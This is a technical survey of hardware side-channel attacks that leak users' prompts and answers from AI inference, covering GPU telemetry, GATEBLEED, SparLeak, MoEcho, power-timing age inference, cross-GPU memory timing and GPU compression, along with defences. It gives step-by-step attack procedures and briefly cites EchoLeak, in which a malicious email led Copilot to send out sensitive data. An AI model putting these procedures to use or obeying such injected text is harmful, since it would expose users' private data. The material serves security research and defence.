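When the researchers reported the leak, Nvidia advised disabling telemetry in more security-sensitive uses, such as MIG and confidential computing, in which the hardware protects data even from the machine's owner. It also said it was evaluating how much more telemetry it could safely expose.

The advice helps only where operators follow it. In *Privacy Leakage from Recurrent State in LLM Inference*, Fu, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that a program running inside one MIG partition of an A100 could still read the whole GPU's power draw without administrator rights.

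Turning telemetry off for everyone would also remove a possible tool for oversight. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) uses nine readings taken once a second, including clock speed, power and temperature, to recognise AI training on Nvidia GPUs. Chaudhuri and colleagues suggest that administrators keep access to all the sensors while customers see only basic figures such as utilisation and memory use.

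Nvidia was less concerned about another leak between partitions. In *PAGE404*, Nazaraliyev, Zhang and Abu-Ghazaleh (2026) measured delays in moving data between CPU and GPU memory on Nvidia's GH200. They used these delays to estimate, from one MIG partition, how many tokens a language model was processing in another, with an average error of 4.6 tokens. Nvidia acknowledged the findings but didn't consider them a security issue, partly because the leaked information was coarse.

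### GATEBLEED: timing a matrix unit as it wakes

GATEBLEED attacks a CPU, not a GPU. Intel's Xeon Scalable processors have, since the fourth generation, included a matrix-multiplication unit called Advanced Matrix Extensions (AMX) in their cores. When the unit is idle, the chip gradually cuts its power (power gating), and the next multiplication has to wait for the unit to power back up. Kalyanapu and colleagues found that one multiplication takes about 50 clock cycles when the unit is fully powered, and 600, 6,000, 9,000 or 20,000 cycles after progressively longer idle periods.

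The attacker exploits this by running a program on the same core as the victim's model and timing the program's own multiplication. A fast result means the model has used AMX recently. In some cases, the attacker can instead time the model's replies over a network. The timing reveals private information if the model uses AMX more for some inputs than for others.

One example is an early-exit model, which stops partway through if it is confident of its answer. Models tend to be more confident about examples from their training data, so an early exit suggests that the input was one of them. Working out whether a particular record was in the training data is called membership inference. On a 24-layer transformer built so that it could stop after 12 layers, AMX timing identified 78 per cent of the training examples and wrongly flagged 16 per cent of the other inputs, an overall accuracy of 81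 per cent.

An attacker who checked many records would get a lot of false alarms. If 100 of 1,000 records were in the training data, the test would correctly flag 78 of those 100 but wrongly flag 144 of the other 900.

Mixture-of-experts models also vary their work with the input, because the text determines which experts they use. The team's test model had two experts, one with 24 layers and the other with fewer:

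| Difference in layers | Expert identified correctly |
|---|---|
| 8 or more | 100% |
| 6 | 96% |
| 4 | 82% |
| 3 | 69% |
| 2 | 46% |

Guessing between two experts would be right about half the time, so the leak disappears when the experts differ by two layers. The researchers based their test on Mixtral, a published language model, but Mixtral's experts are all the same size. The attack may reveal little about which expert is chosen in models with same-size experts.

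Although the leak comes from power management, it doesn't depend on changes in clock speed. The delays remained when the team turned off Turbo Boost, and a gap of 9,000 cycles remained even with the clock fixed at 800 megahertz. Changing the numbers in the multiplication didn't affect the delays either. Kalyanapu and colleagues mention Thor, another attack on AMX, which does depend on the data. It uses a timing difference in the unit's lowest power state to learn how many of the matrix entries are zero.

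Intel confirmed the GATEBLEED findings, and in June 2024 Lenovo released firmware for its servers that addresses the most serious variants. Holding AMX in one power state is another defence. Keeping it powered on increases power consumption by up to 12 per cent, while keeping it in the deepest power-saving state slows programs by 35 per cent.

The researchers consider it more practical to reset the unit whenever the core switches programs. At fewer than ten switches per second, this increases power use by less than 2 per cent and slows programs by less than 2 per cent. At 1,000 switches per second, it uses about 12 per cent more power and slows programs by 30 per cent.

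### SparLeak: tracking what a language model looks up

A language model stores intermediate results for each token in a key-value cache, which it reads when processing later tokens. Despite the name, this cache is ordinary data in the GPU's memory. A standard model reads the whole cache for each new token, which becomes slow for long texts. Sparse attention reads only the entries that seem most relevant, such as the top 10 per cent, so the pattern of memory accesses depends on the text.

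SparLeak targets services that put the same public instructions before every private question. In one of the researchers' examples, the instructions were about 2,000 tokens long, and the model read different parts of them for a question about asthma than for one about obesity. An attacker who can tell which parts the model reads can therefore make a good guess at the illness.

The attacker runs an ordinary program on the same GPU as the model, with no partition between them. The tests used an Nvidia L20. The attack works like this:

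1. In advance, the attacker runs questions of their own through a copy of the model and records how its lookups vary with the question and the answer.
2. While the victim's model processes a prompt, the attacker's program fills parts of the GPU's L2 cache, a hardware cache that both programs use, and checks how much of its data the model pushes out. This shows roughly how often the model has read each page, or block, of the key-value cache.
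3. While the model generates its answer, the program monitors the TLB, a small store of recently used address translations, by timing its own memory accesses. This shows which pages the model reads for each new token.
4. One page holds the entries for several tokens, so the attacker's software estimates which of them the model used.
5. Classifiers trained on the data from step 1 turn the pattern into an attribute of the question or a token of the answer.

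Chen and colleagues tested three language models with three kinds of sparse attention. On average, the attack identified attributes of a question with 90.9 per cent accuracy and recovered 87.3 per cent of the tokens in the answers. The ranges below cover all nine combinations of model and sparse attention, and the last column assumes that all the options are equally common:

| Attribute | Number of options | Accuracy | Chance |
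|---|---|---|---|
| Patient's illness | 60 | 80.5–98.8% | 1.7% |
| Patient's blood group | 8 | 55.2–99.8% | 12.5% |
| Patient's gender | 2 | 90.6–100% | 50% |
| Entity in a financial question | 70 | 80.3–94.8% | 1.4% |
| Area of law in a legal question | 15 | 87.6–95.6% | 6.7% |

The test conditions favoured the attacker. The team generated the medical questions by filling templates from lists of attributes, which probably made them more uniform than real questions. To recover the answers, the classifier chose each token from candidates the attacker had collected from similar answers, so it couldn't recover a name or number that wasn't among them. The attack also assumes that the key-value entries for the public instructions stay in the same place in memory between requests.

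The attacker doesn't need the model's weights, though. When the team trained the classifiers by sending questions to the victim's service and measuring its activity on the shared GPU, accuracy was about the same. The measurements slowed the victim's model by less than 8 per cent, which an operator could mistake for normal variation.

A service could obscure the pattern by making some of the lookups random, but this makes the answers worse. Replacing 30 per cent of the selected tokens at random in one model reduced the attack's average success from 90 to 73 per cent, but it also reduced the answers' ROUGE score, which measures how closely they match a reference text, from 0.48 to 0.16. Partitioning the hardware cache and TLB between customers would block the attacker's measurements without changing the model, but it requires support from the GPU or the software that manages it.

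*MoEcho* (Ding, Xu and colleagues, 2025) recovered prompts and answers on a GPU before SparLeak did. It exploited the choice of experts in DeepSeek-V2 Lite, which uses 6 of 64 experts in a layer for each token. The load on 353 of the model's 1,664 experts differed significantly between prompts about the common cold and prompts about haemophilia, and the load on 85 differed even between prompts about two types of cancer.

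The team reports 99.8 per cent success in inferring patients' private details from healthcare prompts and 92.8 per cent in reconstructing answers. On an Nvidia A6000, the attack used the TLB and the GPU's performance counters. SparLeak doesn't need access to these counters.

*SLAC* (2026) monitors the system-level cache on Apple's chips, as *EXAM* did to steal pixels. A language model starts by looking up each token in a large table, and these lookups push the attacker's data out of the cache. Several tokens can leave similar traces, so the attacker uses a copy of the model to work out which best fits the sentence.

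### Different steps or different numbers

The three main attacks measure different things, and only two of them depend on the input:

| Attack | What the attacker measures | What varies with the input |
|---|---|---|
| Energon | power and temperature of the GPU | not tested; the signal follows the model's design |
| GATEBLEED | time for the matrix unit to respond | how recently the model used the unit |
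| SparLeak | delays in the GPU's cache and TLB | which pages of memory the model reads |

GATEBLEED, SparLeak and MoEcho exploit models that run different calculations or read different memory addresses for different inputs, which constant-time code avoids. Older pixel attacks similarly exploited the branches and lookup tables in Firefox's filters. Developers could remove such leaks by making a model do the same work for every input, but this would make it much slower. Kalyanapu and colleagues estimate that running all 16 experts in a model that normally uses 2 would take up to eight times as long.

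Hot Pixels and GPU.zip leaked pixels even when the GPU ran the same steps for black and white ones. Of the three main attacks on AI workloads, SparLeak comes closest to recovering a user's data on a GPU, but it uses neither compression nor clock frequency.

### Inferring age from a GPU's power

Fu and colleagues' work is closer to the pixel attacks because it uses a GPU's power consumption to learn something about a user. They studied language models that condense earlier text into a recurrent state, a fixed-size set of numbers that the model updates with every token. If a service keeps this state between requests, it also keeps traces of what the user wrote.

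One of these models, Granite-4.0-H-Tiny, is also a mixture-of-experts model, and the state influences which experts it uses. On an A100, the attack works like this:

1. The service processes the same public text in 16 sessions at once. One session is private, and the other 15 are identical copies of a public one.
2. The public sessions all use the same experts, so the private session adds work wherever it uses different ones.
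3. The extra work makes the computation last longer, so the GPU's power drops later.
4. The attacker repeatedly reads the power of the whole GPU, without administrator rights, and notes when it drops.
5. After repeating this with four different public sessions, the attacker converts the delays into an estimate of the user's age.

In a test with 32 private sessions, power dropped an average of 1.1 seconds later than in control runs with only public sessions. The researchers then estimated the ages of 60 synthetic authors with an average error of 7.8 years, compared with 11.3 for always guessing the median age. The average error was 9.6 years in a more realistic version, where one client both requested the computations and read the power. The service let this client add text to the private sessions but not read them.

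Of the attacks on data-centre GPUs, this is the closest parallel to the pixel attacks, but the attacker uses the time at which power drops rather than the power level. That timing depends on how many experts the model runs, not directly on the values in its matrices.

### Leaks from the numbers alone

Fu and colleagues also tested whether the values themselves leak. They implemented one of a model's calculations on an FPGA, a chip with reconfigurable circuits. The calculation read the same addresses in the same order and used the same coefficients for everyone, so only the recurrent state differed between people.

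An attack based on the chip's power use correctly identified a private fact with four possible values for 51 of 64 people. When the chip processed public data instead, the same attack was correct for 18 people, close to the 16 expected from guessing.

Hot Pixels had reported the same kind of effect in its test loops. But the FPGA attack requires physical access to the circuit board, and its researchers repeated each part of the calculation 6,400 times per person. The chip's clock ran at a constant 10 megahertz, so the leak came from power, not throttling.

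Electromagnetic signals can also reveal the words a model generates. Alhalawani, Acar and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Edge LLMs*, placed a magnetic probe under the processor of a Raspberry Pi 5, a small single-board computer, while it ran a language model. With 97.2 per cent accuracy, they identified which of 50 sensitive words the model was generating. They too kept the clock speed constant.

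*Kraken* (2026) detected differences between a GPU's electromagnetic signals for fixed and random inputs, even at a distance. Detecting such a difference is much easier than recovering the input itself.

### No known attack through GPU frequency or compression

As of December 2026, no published attack appears to recover an AI model's inputs from changes in a GPU's clock frequency or from its memory compression. Mohammadi, Hashemi and Mohammadi (2026), in *Securing Deep Learning Hardware*, group the known leaks from neural networks by source: caches, memory, timing, power, electromagnetic signals and switching between programs. They describe several attacks that reconstructed input images from power consumption, but on FPGAs rather than GPUs.

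Chen and colleagues compare SparLeak with eight earlier attacks on language models, which relied on response times, the order in which a service handled requests, network traffic or CPU caches. *Confidential Computing on Heterogeneous CPU-GPU Systems* (2024) does list Hot Pixels and GPU.zip, but only as ways to steal pixels and browsing data.

These surveys could have missed such an attack. Mohammadi and colleagues cover only 30 to 40 studies, mainly from 2020 to 2025. A few searches of the preprint server arXiv also found no such attack, but they would miss work that was published only elsewhere or that described the leak in other terms.

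Researchers may also simply not have tried. Chaudhuri and colleagues had the power and temperature readings but used them only to identify models. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* uses clock speed only to recognise the type of work a GPU is doing.

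## What the pixel attacks needed and what AI inference offers

One possible reason there is no known attack on AI through clock frequency or compression is that few people have looked for one. Another is that AI inference (running a trained model on an input) gives an attacker much less control than a browser does. A page that stole pixels could set up almost every part of the measurement itself. The table compares this with an attacker who shares a data-centre GPU with an AI service, and with a hostile page or app that runs on a phone or laptop alongside a local model.

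| What the pixel attacker could do | Shared data-centre GPU | Local model on a phone or laptop |
|---|---|---|
| Have the secret processed again and again | Rarely, since a user normally sends a prompt once | Rarely |
| Choose the operation | No, the model is fixed | No |
| Isolate one pixel | No, the GPU processes whole prompts, often from several users | No, but there is usually only one user |
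| Reduce it to two values | No, but some facts about a prompt are yes-or-no | The same |
| Copy it over millions of pixels | No | No |
| Calibrate on known pixels | Yes, with the attacker's own prompts | Yes, with the same model and type of device |
| Time the result | Yes, with precise timers | Yes, but less precisely from a web page |

### One prompt among many

A pixel attacker decides how often the GPU processes the secret. Hot Pixels ran its filters hundreds of times for each reading. A language model, by contrast, normally processes a user's prompt once before it starts to answer.

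To generate each new token, a GPU running a standard model reads the whole key-value cache, including the entries derived from the prompt. Over a 500-token answer, it therefore reads those entries about 500 times. But each time it also reads the model's weights, which are much larger and the same for every user.

Meta's Llama 3 8B illustrates the proportions. At 16 bits per number, its weights take about 16 gigabytes. The model has 32 layers, and in each layer a token adds eight sets of 128 keys and eight sets of 128 values to the cache:

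32 · 8 · 128 · 2 · 2 bytes = 131,072 bytes

A 1,000-token prompt adds 131 megabytes, or about 0.8 per cent of what the GPU reads for each new token. Even if compression halved that data, total traffic would fall by only 0.4 per cent. By comparison, in the GPU.zip attack on Intel's i7-8700, a white pixel produced about twice as much traffic as a black one.

A busy service also processes many requests in one batch. Suppose each of N requests adds an independent amount to the GPU's power or memory traffic, with standard deviation σ. The other N − 1 requests then create noise of σ · √(N − 1). In a batch of 32, that noise is about 5.6 times the typical effect of the victim's data. To reduce the noise to the size of that effect, the attacker would have to average about 31 repetitions of the victim's prompt, each batched with different requests.

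The attack that inferred users' ages from a GPU's power draw avoided this noise by filling the rest of the batch with identical public sessions. An ordinary customer usually can't do that, because the service's software decides which requests to process together.

### Yes-or-no facts about a prompt

A language model has no equivalent of the browser features that isolate and enlarge a pixel. Its layers combine information from many tokens, so most of the numbers it calculates depend on more than one token.

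An attacker may still be able to add text to the prompt, much as attackers using CRIME and BREACH placed guesses next to a secret, because an AI assistant that reads emails or web pages takes in text from strangers along with the user's private data. But no known attack uses added text to make that data leak through clock speed or compression, and anyone who can add text may have an easier way to steal it. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (Forough, Kogias and Haddadi, 2026) describes EchoLeak, a 2025 exploit in which one malicious email could make Microsoft Copilot send out sensitive data without any action by the user.

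Although the attacker can't reduce a prompt to two values, they can look for a fact about it that has only two possible answers. Song, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *A Footprint-Sensitive Cross-GPU Timing Channel Through the Shared Host Memory Subsystem*, worked out whether a language model had refused a request. Their attacker used one GPU in a server while the model ran on another:

1. The model kept some of its data in the server's main memory, which both GPUs reached through the same memory controller.
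2. While the model generated an answer, its transfers to main memory delayed the attacker's own reads.
3. The attacker measured how long the delays continued and estimated the length of the answer from that.
4. An unusually short answer suggested a refusal.

The estimated lengths put answers in almost the right order, with a rank correlation of 0.99. The attack recognised refusals with up to 95.5 per cent balanced accuracy, which is the average of its accuracy on refusals and on other answers, but this only works for models that refuse briefly. The whole procedure also failed on about a third of newly started copies of the victim's program, and a production system that moved data in short bursts gave no usable signal.

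### Calibrating with a public model

An attacker targeting AI may be better placed to calibrate. Pixel attackers calibrated by timing black and white squares, but someone with a copy of the victim's model can record its behaviour on thousands of chosen prompts, as in SparLeak. If the model's weights are public, anyone can do this.

Recordings also reduce how much information the attacker needs. Choosing among N equally likely candidates takes log₂ N bits, so identifying one of SparLeak's 60 illnesses takes just under 6 bits. The attacker doesn't have to reconstruct the prompt, but the right answer has to be among the candidates.

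Recordings made on one computer may not match measurements from another. In Hot Pixels, website recognition accuracy fell by almost half when recordings from one Mac were used on another with the same type of chip. Batch size and software version could also change measurements of an AI service.

Timing is easier too, because an attacker who rents a GPU can run ordinary programs on it instead of scripts in a browser. In one test by Song and colleagues, the attacker's reading times differed by a median of 80 nanoseconds between two kinds of activity on the victim's GPU. Browser timers are far too coarse to detect such a difference in a single measurement.

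### A local model beside a hostile page

A local model usually serves one user at a time, so the attacker doesn't have to separate the victim's data from other users'. It may also run on the same kinds of integrated GPU that leaked pixels. A hostile page could keep the chip at its power limit with its own calculations, as the Hertzbleed pixel attack did, and watch for changes in speed while the model ran.

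An attacker would have little time to read data from a local AI model. On a fanless MacBook, Hot Pixels needed more than 20 seconds to read one enlarged pixel, and often misread it. A local model might finish a short answer before the attacker had gained one bit. Its calculations would also use varied numbers instead of copies of a single colour.

It is also unclear whether GPUs compress data during local AI inference, because Wang and colleagues demonstrated compression on integrated GPUs only for textures. Software for a local model may store its numbers in plain buffers instead, and there seems to be no published test of whether these chips compress them. A hostile program is more likely to learn when the model is running and for how long. Attacks through memory addresses can reveal more. SLAC, for example, recovered text on Apple's chips.

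### Copying a small image pixel by pixel

Many image-recognition models take pictures of 224 by 224 pixels, or 50,176 in total. If a page could frame such a picture in black and white, the time to copy it would follow from the speeds of the pixel attacks:

- GPU.zip read at most 6.2 pixels per second, so it would take 50,176 / 6.2 ≈ 8,093 seconds, or 2.2 hours.
- Hot Pixels took 8.1 seconds per pixel on its best device, so it would take 50,176 · 8.1 ≈ 406,000 seconds, or 4.7 days.

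At the accuracies reported for those devices, each copy would contain at least 3,000 wrong pixels. Hot Pixels also tested shorter readings of 1.6 seconds, which would cut its time to 22 hours but get about one pixel in seven wrong. The full-colour method that the Hertzbleed team tested takes 24 readings per pixel. If each reading took as long as it does in black and white, GPU.zip would need a little over two days and Hot Pixels nearly four months.

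The picture would have to stay available and unchanged throughout the attack. A profile photograph on a website can, but an AI service may process an uploaded image in well under a second and then move on to another user's.

These rates don't carry over directly to AI inference, because they describe how fast a page can repeat an experiment on one enlarged pixel. An image model processes all the pixels together and soon combines them, so an attacker can't measure them one by one. At best, each run of the model would give the attacker a measurement that depended on the whole picture.

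An attack on AI could also be faster than these figures suggest, since the attacker may not need the pixels. Learning which of 1,000 categories a picture belongs to takes about 10 bits, compared with 50,176 for a black-and-white copy. Speed also depends on the type of leak. The cache attack on Firefox read 267 pixels per second, a rate that would copy the same picture in about three minutes.

### Compression that software has to request

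Nvidia introduced compute data compression with the A100 in 2020. Unlike the compression in GPU.zip, it works on the arrays of numbers used in scientific computing and AI. Nvidia advertised up to four times the bandwidth to main GPU memory and to the L2 cache, and up to twice the effective capacity of that cache.

*Optimizing CUDA Applications for NVIDIA A100 GPU* (Thomas-Collignon and Mehta, 2020) explains how the GPU compresses data. If two neighbouring cache lines, 256 bytes in total, contain enough zeros or similar bytes, the GPU compresses them to 128 or 64 bytes without losing any information. The data still takes up its full space in memory, but the GPU moves fewer bytes.

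A program has to request this compression for each block of memory it reserves. According to NVIDIA's *Virtual Memory Management*, the block may still not be compressible, for example because hardware resources are limited, so the program has to check.

This is close to the contract Wang and colleagues proposed for graphics. Their proposal would let a program exempt sensitive data from compression, whereas Nvidia leaves all such data uncompressed unless a program requests compression. An AI service that never requests it should therefore be safe from leaks through this feature.

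When a program does use the feature, its speed can depend on its data. Thomas-Collignon and Mehta tested a simulation of a wave spreading through an array that at first contained mostly zeros. Compression made the simulation 1.2 to 1.75 times as fast, but helped less as the wave filled the array. They were demonstrating a performance feature, but anyone timing the program could have learned something about how far the wave had spread.

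The order in which a program reads its data can matter even more. In another of their tests, the GPU combined long lists in which every number was 1.0. Compression reduced the time from 3.6 to 1.74 milliseconds with one access order but increased it to 37.6 with another. An AI developer therefore can't turn compression on everywhere and expect a benefit. The feature may also be hard to get working. In the Nvidia forum post *Compute data compression does not work*, a user reported running the company's own sample program on an A100 and finding no significant speedup and no traffic through the compressor.

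No published study appears to have measured whether compute data compression leaks an AI model's inputs. Researchers could test this directly by turning compression on, giving a model different prompts of the same length and comparing the memory traffic. The difference might be small, because the numbers inside a model often vary too much to compress well. But blocks of zeros would compress, so a service that padded short prompts with zeros might reveal how long the prompts were.

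The general risk is not new to Nvidia, whose research website lists the Safecracker paper by Tsai and colleagues.

### What GPU partitions still share

Dividing a GPU between customers with Nvidia's Multi-Instance GPU (MIG) feature should make attacks through the L2 cache, such as SparLeak, harder. But partitions still share some hardware and software, including the power sensor that Energon read. *Veiled Pathways* describes other leaks between partitions that an attacker can exploit without administrator rights.

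Nazaraliyev and colleagues found one in the GH200, which combines a CPU and a GPU in one module. When a program on the GPU repeatedly uses data in CPU memory, the system moves that data to GPU memory to speed up access. The GPU counts these accesses and by default triggers the move after 256. All partitions share a pool of roughly 360 to 380 counters.

A spy can bring one of its own counters almost to the limit and wait. If a neighbour then uses enough different parts of CPU memory, the GPU reassigns the spy's counter, and the expected move doesn't happen. Two cooperating programs used this to send about 8,500 bits per second between partitions, with 1.5 per cent errors. That speed requires the sender to deliberately control its memory accesses, and a language model doesn't encode its prompt for a spy this way. The researchers' attack on language models recovered the model type and an estimate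 of the number of tokens, but not the text.

Giving each customer a separate GPU removes most of the shared hardware, but the attack by Song and colleagues worked between separate GPUs. The researchers could reduce its accuracy to chance by assigning the customers to different memory controllers.

Connections between GPUs can also leak information. In *NVBleed*, Zhang, Marquez and colleagues (2025) studied NVLink, Nvidia's fast link between GPUs. On Google's cloud, they read NVLink's traffic counters from one virtual machine and identified which 3D character a program in another virtual machine was drawing. Their F1 score, which counts both missed and false identifications, was over 88 per cent. This leak depended on the content of the victim's work. However, the attacker had to install an older driver to read the counters, and the GPUs were V100s, the generation before the A100.

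### What confidential computing hides

In confidential computing, the customer's program runs in a virtual machine whose memory the processor encrypts, and the GPU extends this protection to AI workloads. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025) examines the version on Nvidia's H100. That version is designed for an attacker who may control the server's operating system and intercept traffic between the CPU and the GPU, so it encrypts that traffic.

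The GPU has to decrypt data to calculate with it. According to *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025), the H100 doesn't encrypt its own memory or its NVLink traffic, while the newer B100 encrypts both. Encrypting memory hides the values but doesn't by itself hide how many bytes the GPU moves, so compression could still leak information about the data.

Confidential mode blocks some of the routes that attacks on AI have used. NVIDIA turns off all performance counters in this mode so that attackers can't use them as side channels. In one configuration described in NVIDIA's *Trusted Computing Solutions Release Notes*, each confidential virtual machine has a whole GPU to itself. Energon and SparLeak relied on sharing a chip with the victim, which an attacker could do here only by some other means, such as breaking into the confidential virtual machine. A server can still host several of these machines,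 each with its own GPU. Song and colleagues tested their attack across processes, containers and user accounts, but not between confidential virtual machines.

Encryption doesn't hide everything about the communication between the CPU and the GPU either. According to slides for *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, Nvidia's system secures bulk data "but not always the context around it". For example, it encrypted the contents of certain control messages, but not the data that organised them in a queue. The server's owner can also measure the server's power consumption from outside, without reading the GPU's sensors. This would reveal when the server was busy, but there is no evidence that it would reveal a prompt.

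Forough and colleagues list side-channel leakage during text generation among six open problems for confidential AI systems. They also cite a 2025 survey of more than 600 IT leaders in which 18 per cent said their organisations used confidential computing in production and another 57 per cent said theirs were testing it. Many AI services therefore probably run without confidential computing.

### The conversation on the screen

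Pixel stealing already threatens AI users more directly, because an app has to display a conversation for the user to read it. Pixnapping's attack on Perplexity targeted the displayed conversation, and the attacker could repeat each measurement as often as needed.

Saved conversations also give the attacker more chances to steal the text. A model may process a prompt only once, but the app can display it again weeks later. Confidential computing in the data centre doesn't protect the text once it reaches the screen, and neither does running the model on the phone.

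Copying a full phone screen of 1,080 by 2,400 pixels would take about two weeks at Pixnapping's best rate of 2.1 pixels per second. Reading text could be much faster with Stone's method, which reads only a few chosen pixels per character. Identifying one of 64 possible characters takes six readings, so a 500-character answer would take 3,000 readings, or about 24 minutes. This estimate assumes the attacker knows the font and the position of every character and makes no mistakes. Those conditions are harder to meet for a long answer than for a six-digit login code.
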